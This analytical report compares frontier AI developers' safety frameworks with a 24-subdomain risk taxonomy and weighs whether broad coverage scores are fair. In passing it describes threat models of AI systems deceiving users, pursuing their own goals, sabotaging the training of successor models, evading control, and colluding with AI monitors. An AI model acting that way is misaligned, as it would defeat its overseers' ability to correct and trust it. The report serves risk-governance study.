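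The MIT team does not seem to have published a review of frontier developers yet. Thompson's slides for the US standards agency NIST, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, list such a review among the gaps his team "would like help to fill". *Unmitigated?* also suggests it as future work, without giving a date.

In mid-November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still described its review in general terms, as covering "companies and other organizations". The website menu on its *AI Risk Mitigations* page linked to company disclosures but not to a separate study of frontier developers.

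A repeat of the existing study might soon include at least one of them. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told potential investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Few of the 13 developers in the MIT sample acknowledged a similar risk.

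## Which subdomains do frontier safety frameworks rarely address?

Eighteen of the repository's 24 subdomains appear in at most one of nine current frameworks, and 11 of those appear in none. All nine frameworks address some kind of cyberattack or weapon, and most address dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The frameworks leave out nearly everything about misinformation, overreliance, jobs and the environment.

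Some of these gaps are specific to company frameworks. Laws and policies often address privacy and opaque models, for example, but rarely AI welfare, multi-agent risks or the concentration of power.

### Which frameworks the comparison includes

The comparison below covers nine developers, in these versions:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, July 2026
- the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of xAI (2026), June 2026
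- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, April 2026
- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, April 2026
- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), February 2026
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025
- the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA, as METR compared them in December 2025

A framework gets a tick for a subdomain if the developer lists that risk among those it manages, or describes a test or safeguard for it. A passing mention doesn't count. Each passage counts towards the subdomain it fits best, except that tests for weapons and hacking skills count towards both 4.2 and 7.2, which overlap.

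For Google DeepMind, the table uses the five risk areas that METR listed for version 3.0. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, reports that version 3.1 merged two of them, misalignment and machine-learning research. The entries for Amazon, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA also follow each developer's list of risk areas, so a remark elsewhere in their frameworks could add a tick. The placements are this report's interpretation, and another reader would probably move a few.

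| Subdomain | Frameworks (of 9) | Basis for the placement, or the closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly always (8 or 9)** | | |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 9 | All, though Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks and Cohere lists no weapons |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 9 | All, through measures against theft of the model |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 8 | All except Cohere: skill at making weapons, hacking or AI research |
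| **Sometimes (5 to 7)** | | |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 6 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI: misalignment or loss of control |
| **In a minority (2 to 4)** | | |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 4 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI: manipulation |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA: unlawful discrimination |
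| **Almost never (0 or 1)** | | |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 1 | Cohere: child sexual exploitation |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 1 | Microsoft: phishing, as a medium cyber risk |
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 1 | Anthropic, in part: the global balance of power, and misuse by insiders |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 1 | Anthropic: commitments that depend on what competitors do |
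| 6.5 Governance failure | 1 | Anthropic: plans to promote outside oversight of all developers |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 1 | Cohere: insecure code |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 1 | Anthropic: study of a model's internal workings |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 0 | Microsoft leaves "culturally contextual" risks to a different programme |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 0 | xAI secures the personal data it holds |
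| 3.1 False or misleading information | 0 | xAI measures deception, which is deliberate |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 0 | None |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 0 | xAI trains its models against sycophancy |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 0 | Anthropic considers AI that people rely on heavily, but only as a sabotage risk |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 0 | Anthropic and Microsoft assess whether AI can replace researchers |
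| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 0 | None |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 0 | None |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 0 | None |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 0 | Microsoft uses groups of agents as a testing method |

The nine frameworks cover an average of 5 subdomains each, or 21%. Together they cover 13, or 54%.

Anthropic has the most ticks (eight), but a stricter reader might not count four of them, which are based on passages about competitors, outside oversight, insiders and interpretability. Amazon has the fewest (three). Cohere and Google DeepMind each have five but share only two (2.2 and 4.2).

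### What the most common ticks include

Anthropic and Cohere are both marked as covering subdomain 4.2, but they address different dangers within it. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Cohere lists malware but no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

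If the repository split subdomain 4.2 into cyberattacks and weapons, each half would get eight ticks out of nine. Nuclear and radiological weapons alone would get fewer. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI include them in their main categories, while OpenAI and Meta only plan further work on them.

The content behind the six ticks for 7.1 varies even more. Anthropic warns that an AI system with wide access inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's planned response includes monitoring and regular public reports on what its models can do and how they tend to behave.

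xAI tests agents in closed environments and measures how prone its models are to deception, though it calls exact loss-of-control scenarios speculative. Microsoft lists loss of control as a tracked capability but has set no thresholds for it, because it is still researching how to test for it before release. OpenAI mainly promises research. If a tick required a threshold with safeguards, 7.1 would have at most four.

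Even so, developers pay much more attention to misalignment in their frameworks than elsewhere. In the MIT team's study of public documents, only 2 of the 13 large listed developers acknowledged this risk.

### Where manipulation belongs

Four developers list manipulation or persuasion as a risk, but no single subdomain in the repository covers it. Microsoft defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", which fits subdomain 7.2 (dangerous capabilities). But the harm would most likely come from someone running an influence campaign, which fits 4.1. If a criminal used the model to deceive one person, the risk would fit 4.3.

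Manipulation can also belong under 7.1, when an AI system manipulates people in pursuit of its own goals. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic calls for evidence that AI models have no tendency to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic addresses this kind of manipulation but sets no threshold for a model that helps someone rig an election.

The table counts manipulation under 4.1 because most of the developers that define it have large-scale harm in mind. Giving the same passage three or four ticks would exaggerate how much of the list it covers. Even one tick overstates the coverage, since 4.1 also includes censorship and mass surveillance, and none of the nine lists either as a risk area.

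Most of these commitments are also limited. Microsoft has no thresholds for manipulation and says it is still studying how to test for it, though it bans customers from using its AI services to manipulate people. xAI names manipulation as one of its four main risk areas and describes how it addresses the other three, but has no section on manipulation. According to METR, NVIDIA's framework has no capability thresholds at all. Under the stricter rule, 4.1 would therefore keep at most one of its four ticks, Google DeepMind's.

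OpenAI covers manipulation only in its second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It sets out three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Counting this document would give subdomain 4.1 a fifth tick.

### Security as a risk and as a safeguard

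The nine ticks for subdomain 2.2 mostly come from measures to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR found measures to secure weights in 11 of the 12 frameworks it compared, including all nine here.

Developers usually present this security as a way to prevent other harms, such as a terrorist using a stolen model to design a pathogen. If a tick required tests of the model itself, as it does in the study by Coggins and colleagues, subdomain 2.2 would fall from the top of the table to near the bottom.

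xAI would have the best claim to keep its tick. It names the circumvention of safeguards as a main concern and tests whether users can talk a model out of its restrictions (a "jailbreak"). It also works on attacks that hijack applications built on its Grok models. In addition, it tries to stop outsiders from copying a model's abilities by collecting large amounts of its written reasoning.

The same question arises for 7.4. Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to detect misalignment. It does not list opaque models as a separate danger. But if a security measure counts as coverage of 2.2, an interpretability measure should count as coverage of 7.4.

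### Discrimination and child sexual exploitation

METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular areas of use and do not focus only on catastrophes. This explains why only these two list discrimination. Both limit it to unlawful discrimination, so their definitions would exclude a model that portrays a group unfairly without breaking any law, which subdomain 1.1 covers.

Microsoft also mentions bias, but as a remaining risk that it should describe in a model's documentation. It expects the businesses that build on the model to do much of the further testing and mitigation. If any mention counted, subdomain 1.1 would have three ticks.

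Cohere is also the only one of the nine for which METR lists child sexual exploitation. The table counts it under subdomain 1.2, which includes illegal material. But 4.3 covers using AI to humiliate or blackmail others, so a scorer who focused on the child in the image rather than the viewer might choose 4.3.

Insecure code, a risk that Cohere includes, is just as hard to place. A model that writes code with security holes has failed at its task, which suggests subdomain 7.3, but attackers can exploit the resulting software, which suggests 2.2.

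### Power centralisation

Of the nine developers, only Anthropic has a threshold that refers to anything like power centralisation (6.1), and that threshold covers only part of the problem.

The threshold is for AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic is concerned that fast progress in areas such as weapons, robotics and energy could threaten international security and cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

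At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers make it hard for all their own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to use AI for catastrophic harm. This would help to prevent a small group inside a company from using its models to seize power. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It does plan to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

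Anthropic sets no limit on the power it could gain by legitimate means. Its policy says that if the company is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It can then continue with its lead intact.

The other half of subdomain 6.1, the unequal distribution of wealth, does not appear, so a strict scorer could reasonably give Anthropic no tick. That would leave 6.1 with zero ticks.

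The other frameworks cover power centralisation even less. The closest passage in OpenAI's second document concerns election interference, which is one way to gain power but belongs under subdomain 4.1. Power centralisation is also awkward to include in a framework, because a developer would have to treat its own success as a possible source of harm.

### Competition and weak oversight

Anthropic's ticks for 6.4 and 6.5 are better supported. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

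Besides the promise to delay if it has a clear lead, Anthropic makes two commitments about its rivals:

- If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

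Anthropic hopes that such commitments will help to avoid a "race to the bottom". They address competitive dynamics more directly than OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. But Anthropic gained this tick in a rewrite that also made its main safety commitments depend more on other companies, and a coverage score does not reflect that loss.

On subdomain 6.5 (governance failure), Anthropic argues that third parties should oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Its published safety plans also include policy work. Both address the gap between AI and its oversight, though neither guarantees better regulation.

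### How close the other frameworks come to the missing risks

Several developers already collect evidence about risks that they don't list. Anthropic judges whether a model can automate AI research by asking if it could replace the company's researchers. Microsoft's autonomy thresholds refer to days of human labour, and to most coding tasks "at the level of expert humans". These measure how well AI can do people's jobs, but both companies use them to predict faster AI progress, and neither connects them to unemployment or inequality (6.2).

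xAI trains its models against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. This could reduce overreliance (5.1) and the spread of falsehoods (3.1), but xAI treats it as a possible contributor to loss of control. A generous scorer might add one tick to each.

A keyword search would produce several false matches. Microsoft refers to a "multi-agent setup", but only as a way to get a model's best performance during testing. Anthropic mentions energy as a field where AI could speed up research, but not the energy that AI consumes. xAI promises to protect personal data in its systems, which is ordinary information security and doesn't address a model that reveals or infers private facts about someone.

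Of all the developers, Anthropic comes closest to addressing multi-agent risks (7.6), with its concern that a model might sabotage its successors. That involves two AI systems, but the danger lies in the first model's goals, so 7.1 fits better. Anthropic also plans to use AI to check the records of its AI development work, but it does not discuss whether the checking AI might collude with the AI it checks.

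### What recent revisions added and dropped

Most of the risks that developers added in 2026 are among the four that the EU's code of practice requires companies to consider. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in February, and in its change log it attributes the update to the code and to the new laws in New York and California. xAI's previous framework (2025) had two major categories, malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version has four, and xAI credits the code for the list.

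The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the company had widened biosecurity to all CBRN weapons and added harmful manipulation. Meta added loss of control in 2026 but has not made manipulation one of its main areas.

As a result, three frameworks, those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, now name all four of the code's risks. Stelling and colleagues had found that only Google DeepMind's did.

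OpenAI and Anthropic have narrowed their main frameworks and use a second document for the risks they are legally required to address. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, then covered manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework a year later. METR listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover only chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework still covers the rest.

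Regulation has therefore broadened the frameworks, but only within domains 4 and 7. Apart from Anthropic's commitments about competitors, none of these revisions added a main category from the repository's other five domains. A developer that follows the EU's list closely will still omit most of the 24 subdomains.

OpenAI's list may change next, since the company is rewriting its framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing certain kinds of training. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. This would strengthen its coverage of subdomain 7.1 but wouldn't necessarily add a new subdomain.

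### Which gaps laws and policies share

In a separate project, the MIT team and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped laws and policies onto the same 24 subdomains, using more than 950 documents from CSET's AGORA collection. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the five subdomains covered by the most documents and the five covered by the fewest. The table compares them with the nine company frameworks.

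| Subdomain | Laws and policies | Company frameworks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Among the most covered | 9 |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Among the most covered | 1 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Among the most covered | 1 |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Among the most covered | 0 |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Among the most covered | 1 |
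| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Among the least covered | 0 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Among the least covered | 0 |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Among the least covered | 0 |
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Among the least covered | 1 |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Among the least covered | 0 |

Four omissions are therefore specific to company frameworks: privacy, unreliable systems, opaque models and governance failure. Privacy is the clearest case, because governments regulate it and most of the large developers in the MIT team's other study acknowledge it. So developers know about this risk and deal with it outside their frameworks.

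Governance failure is the least certain of the four because the MIT team found that the language model tended to overstate a document's coverage when it contained governance-related language, as nearly every law does.

The other five omissions are general. Even researchers have written little about AI welfare and multi-agent risks. By contrast, about half of the large developers acknowledge environmental harm in their reports and policies, but no framework here addresses it.

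The remaining 14 subdomains, which include discrimination, misinformation, overreliance and inequality, appear in neither group, so the mapping doesn't show whether laws cover them better. Most of the documents in the collection are from the US, and many of those are federal proposals. The collection also includes company frameworks, such as the first versions from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but too few to affect the overall pattern much.

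Power centralisation has the widest gap between what researchers discuss and what institutions address. It appears in more of the repository's source documents than security or environmental harm do, but few laws and policies cover it, and no company in the MIT team's study acknowledged it.

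## Is a list of all AI risks unfair to frameworks meant only for catastrophic ones?

A list of all AI risks is partly unfair to these frameworks, which developers write to address sudden harm on a very large scale. Most of the repository's 24 subdomains describe other kinds of risk, so OpenAI's score of 3 out of 24 is a poor measure of its framework's quality.

The score still shows what the framework leaves out, and the usual reasons for a narrow scope don't justify every omission. Some harms could become severe without being sudden, and OpenAI's other documents mostly don't commit the company to act on these harms.

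### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes the fullest case for keeping frameworks narrow. The forum is an industry body and was defending the practice of its own members, which at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

It argues that many developers already have general policies for a wide range of AI risks, but that these may not be adequate for a few extreme risks, which can cause enormous damage before anyone has time to respond. For these risks, a framework supplements the general policies. It specifies a dangerous capability in advance and what the developer must do if a model acquires it, which may include halting development.

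Few risks justify such a drastic response. The forum points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, which helps them put the most resources into the worst dangers. It adds that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks.

According to the forum, frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

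- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do.
- **Severity and scale:** the harm could affect many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** there is a believable route to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to undo.

Individual developers make a similar argument. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve.

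On this view, scoring a framework against all 24 subdomains is like faulting a hospital's mass-casualty plan for leaving out routine infections. The infections matter and may kill more people, but the hospital has other procedures for them.

The comparison works only if those other procedures exist and the hospital has correctly identified which events could cause mass casualties. The forum concedes that developers have no standard number for "severe" and have limited evidence about how extreme harms would happen.

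### OpenAI's five criteria applied to three risks

OpenAI turns this argument into a test with five criteria. According to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, four of them closely match both the forum's features and Meta's four criteria. The fifth is that the danger must be measurable.

The table applies them to one example each from 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm), 6.2 (increased inequality and decline in employment quality) and 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use). OpenAI's framework doesn't work through the last two examples, so the answers are an interpretation of its wording.

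| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | 4.2: a novice makes a known pathogen | 6.2: AI replaces millions of workers | 5.1: vulnerable users rely on a chatbot and come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable route from the capability to severe harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Probably | Only if the cases are added together |
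| Net new | Not achievable at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Yes | No | Yes for each death, no for the total |

The pathogen meets every criterion. OpenAI can test whether a model gives useful help at each of five stages, from initial idea to release.

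Other parts of 4.2 don't fit so well. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because much of the expertise is secret. It therefore promises research on these weapons but sets no threshold. They are an example from OpenAI's own framework of a danger that can be severe but hard to measure.

Job losses fail mainly on the last criterion, because they would probably build up over years and governments could respond with retraining, benefits or taxes. A test of whether a model can do a job also doesn't show how many employers will use it to replace someone. If five million people each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total of $250 billion a year would be enough to meet OpenAI's bar, though it is less clear whether this would count as "economic damage" if employers gained as much as workers lost.

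Overreliance shows a problem with the criteria themselves, because harm spread across many people can fail them whether the cases are counted separately or together. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and each year contributes to the death or grave injury of one in every 500,000, or 2,000 people. Each death is irreversible, but one death is too few to count as severe. The 2,000 cases together are severe, but the developer could intervene after the first ones and prevent the rest.

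OpenAI also seems to accept a less direct route to harm for AI self-improvement than for other risks. Faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly, but OpenAI tracks it because new dangers could emerge faster than the company can find and control them. A critic could make a similar argument about 6.4 (competitive dynamics), since a race between developers could also create dangers faster than they can control them. OpenAI could reply that it can test a model for research skills but not for competitive dynamics, which aren't a property of any model.

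### Where California and the EU draw the line

Some lawmakers have also chosen a narrow scope. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a framework for "catastrophic risk". According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property.

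The definition is concerned with three kinds of model behaviour, which also appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and cases in which the model did not materially contribute.

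Of the three examples above, only the pathogen clearly fits the definition. Gradual job losses are not a single incident, and if a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 different homes, those would probably count as 60 incidents.

The bar for severity varies enormously, even among people who agree that frameworks should cover only the worst risks.

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
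|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register, as cited by the forum | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |

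If an AI system escaped its developer's control and caused an accident that killed 200 people, the accident would count as catastrophic under California's standard but fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. OpenAI now uses both standards, because its Frontier Governance Framework adopts California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supports both sides of the argument. Companies that sign it must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But CSET notes that they must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) from ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, adds risks to societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes.

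A developer can therefore cite the code as support for a short list of priorities, but not as permission to look no further.

The narrow scope of California's SB 53 isn't a judgement that other risks are unimportant either. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a first step, meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later.

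### Do other documents cover the rest?

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it said it would handle the risk through three other measures. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies ban using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates misuse, including influence operations.

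OpenAI's system cards cover more of the gaps. Coggins and colleagues list 13 areas that OpenAI evaluated for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. Most of these areas fit a subdomain fairly easily. For example, hallucinations belong under 3.1 (false or misleading information), and attempts to identify people in pictures belong under 2.1 (compromise of privacy). The table combines this list with the framework and the restrictions on political use.

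| Strongest treatment found | Subdomains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests linked to thresholds and safeguards | 4.2, 6.5, 7.2 | 3 |
| Tests reported in the system card | 1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 2.2, 3.1, 7.1 | 6 |
| Restrictions on users | 4.1 | 1 |
| None of these | The other 14 | 14 |

Adding these documents raises OpenAI's score from 3 of 24 (12.5%) to 10 of 24 (42%). The first row uses Coggins and colleagues' grades, including the doubtful one for 6.5 (governance failure). The system card is from 2025, and OpenAI may have changed its tests since then.

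Anyone who read only the framework could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't test for bias or hallucinations.

But the documents serve different purposes. The framework can lead OpenAI to delay releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it doesn't require OpenAI to hold back a model for being more biased than the last one. Coggins and colleagues point out that it has no specific safeguard guidelines for risks it doesn't prioritise.

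OpenAI also promises to publish test results for each Tracked Category in major releases. Its framework contains no such promise for bias or privacy, so OpenAI could drop those tests without violating the framework.

A usage policy also differs in that it mainly restricts customers. It lets OpenAI ban someone who runs an influence campaign, but it doesn't commit the company to measuring how persuasive its next model is, or to delaying the model if it is too persuasive. Even if OpenAI is right to prefer monitoring after release for this risk, it could still state how much misuse would lead it to restrict a model.

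Fourteen subdomains remain, including jobs, inequality, environmental harm and the concentration of power. OpenAI says governments should deal with some of these. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law focused on the most severe risks and would leave youth protection, electricity and environmental policy to the states.

This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone addresses the risks that the frameworks leave out. Many laws cover privacy, but environmental harm and power centralisation are among the subdomains that laws and policies address least.

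### Would marks for breadth reward the wrong work?

A coverage score could also give developers bad incentives. If any mention counts, a developer could reach 100% by adding a page with one sentence about each subdomain. Another could spend a year improving its tests for biological weapons without raising its score, because that risk already counted as covered.

There is some evidence that lists can lead developers to name risks without saying much about them. For example, xAI names manipulation as a main risk area but gives it no section of its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in regulation, where companies may exploit the definitions of risk categories to reduce their obligations.

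Scorers can stop rewarding passing mentions by counting only risks with tests, thresholds and safeguards. But this would strengthen the incentive to divert effort from catastrophic risks. A developer that wanted a high score would have to build all three for each of the 24 subdomains, including AI welfare, and might take staff away from biosecurity to do it.

If companies already have teams working on privacy and bias, as the Frontier Model Forum's argument implies, describing that work in a framework would divert little effort. Only risks that nobody at the company is working on would require much more, and those are the gaps an outsider would most want to know about.

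There seems to be no study of whether coverage scores have changed what developers work on. For now, the incentives argument is a good reason to avoid counting mentions, but a weaker reason to avoid measuring breadth at all.

### Severe harms that build up slowly

Coggins and colleagues reply that AI capabilities can enable severe harm without being measurable, new or sudden. They cite 2025 work by two philosophers on how AI risks interact. Adam Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which several problems make one another worse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms, which weaken a society until it can no longer withstand a shock.

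For example, suppose AI-generated falsehoods reduce trust in public officials, automation cuts a government's tax revenue, and hospitals come to depend on one AI provider. Each problem develops slowly, and people could correct it. Then a cyberattack shuts down the provider. The hospitals no longer have enough staff who can work without it, the government can't afford a large emergency response, and many people ignore official advice.

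OpenAI's criteria would pick out only the cyberattack, although its death toll would depend heavily on everything that came before.

OpenAI does consider some interactions between risks, warning that a model with both strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could undermine the company's control over every other risk. But both capabilities are already in its framework. ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for managing AI risks, is broader. Under it, organisations should consider how they will account for combinations and sequences of risks, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*.

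A developer's choice of baseline can also obscure slow growth in risk. If each company compares its new model only with models already on the market, every release may seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. OpenAI partly avoids it by giving 2021 as an example of a baseline for "net new", since a fixed date doesn't change when competitors release more dangerous models.

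The objector can still reasonably answer that a framework works by testing a model and, if necessary, holding it back. No test of one model could show that it will be the one that causes a weakened society to collapse. Holding it back would also do little about jobs that people have already lost to competitors' models. And if a framework had to include everything that might contribute to a catastrophe, it could leave out almost nothing.

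Even researchers who want broader frameworks see this difficulty. Capability thresholds are a poor fit for harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, but others doubt that such harms translate easily into risk management terms.

OpenAI's criteria therefore miss some ways AI could cause a catastrophe through accumulating harms, but it doesn't follow that a threshold for inequality would prevent one. Instead of setting a threshold, a developer could commit to developing threat models for inequality, improving measurement and publishing what it learns, as OpenAI does for nuclear weapons.

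### When developers choose their own scope

Another reply is that a company that defines its own scope also sets the standard it is judged by. Under international standards, an organisation should search widely for risks before deciding which ones matter. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to start with a fixed set of risks instead.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion shows why this could be a problem. It made the change in the same version of its framework that introduced the five criteria, so it wrote the criteria, applied them and benefited from having one less risk to track.

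OpenAI can point out that its criteria are public, so anyone can check them. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend that frameworks state such criteria, and suggest plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy, which are close to OpenAI's own. The second version of OpenAI's framework also made AI self-improvement a separate category. It did not keep only the risks that were easy to pass, since it kept cybersecurity, for which OpenAI later placed Astra at the Critical level.

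This is a strong defence of the risks OpenAI chose to keep. It is a weaker defence of leaving out the others, because nobody sees those tested. The EU, which is also concerned with large-scale harm, reached a different conclusion about manipulation and made it one of its four compulsory risks.

OpenAI has argued that society should decide through representative government how to manage frontier AI risks, rather than leave the decision to companies acting alone. The same reasoning supports letting outsiders check a company's choice of which risks its framework covers.

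### Whether a gap is a criticism

A missing tick means that a framework doesn't cover a risk. Readers can check this without deciding whether the framework should cover it. For example, a trade union that wants to know whether OpenAI has promised anything about jobs needs the fact that OpenAI's framework has no tests for job losses, whatever OpenAI's reasons for leaving them out.

The objector can answer that people rarely use scores only to describe. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework "deprioritises" 21 of the 24 subdomains, and recommend that OpenAI prioritise many more risks for evaluation. To support that recommendation, they would have to argue that these risks belong in the framework, which the count alone doesn't show. Readers are also likely to see 12.5% as a failing mark, as it would be in most exams.

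Listing the risks a framework omits avoids some of this unfairness. "OpenAI's framework sets no thresholds for privacy, jobs or environmental harm" is more informative than "OpenAI scored 12.5%" and harder to mistake for a grade.

The list may also seem more complete than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* repeats a warning that risk taxonomies can give this false impression.

### Fairer ways to score

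One compromise is to score frameworks only on severe risks. Scored on the EU's four compulsory risks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could get 75%, with credit for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI sets no thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, or for most forms of loss of control. If credit required thresholds for the whole category, only cyberattacks would count, and the score would fall to 25%.

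Using a short list of severe risks avoids the objection about irrelevant risks, but the results still depend on the scoring rule. Someone also has to decide which risks are severe, and experts in the MIT team's survey rated some risks that frameworks omit among the worst.

Scoring all of a company's documents together gives it credit for work outside its framework. This answers the objection that the company's other policies cover the risks its framework leaves out, but only if the scorer records what each document commits the company to do. In OpenAI's combined score of 42%, a ban on political campaigning counts as much as a threshold that can stop a model's development. The table of treatments above avoids this by keeping them in separate rows.

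The third option is to keep the full list and ask developers to explain each omission. SaferAI already gives some credit for this, though only for four risks. A useful explanation would include which criterion the risk fails, the evidence for that, where else the company deals with the risk, and what would lead the company to reconsider.

For 6.2, OpenAI might write that job losses are gradual and that governments can respond to them. It could name the team that studies job losses and promise to reconsider if they began to outpace governments' ability to respond. This explanation would fit in a paragraph and require no new threshold.

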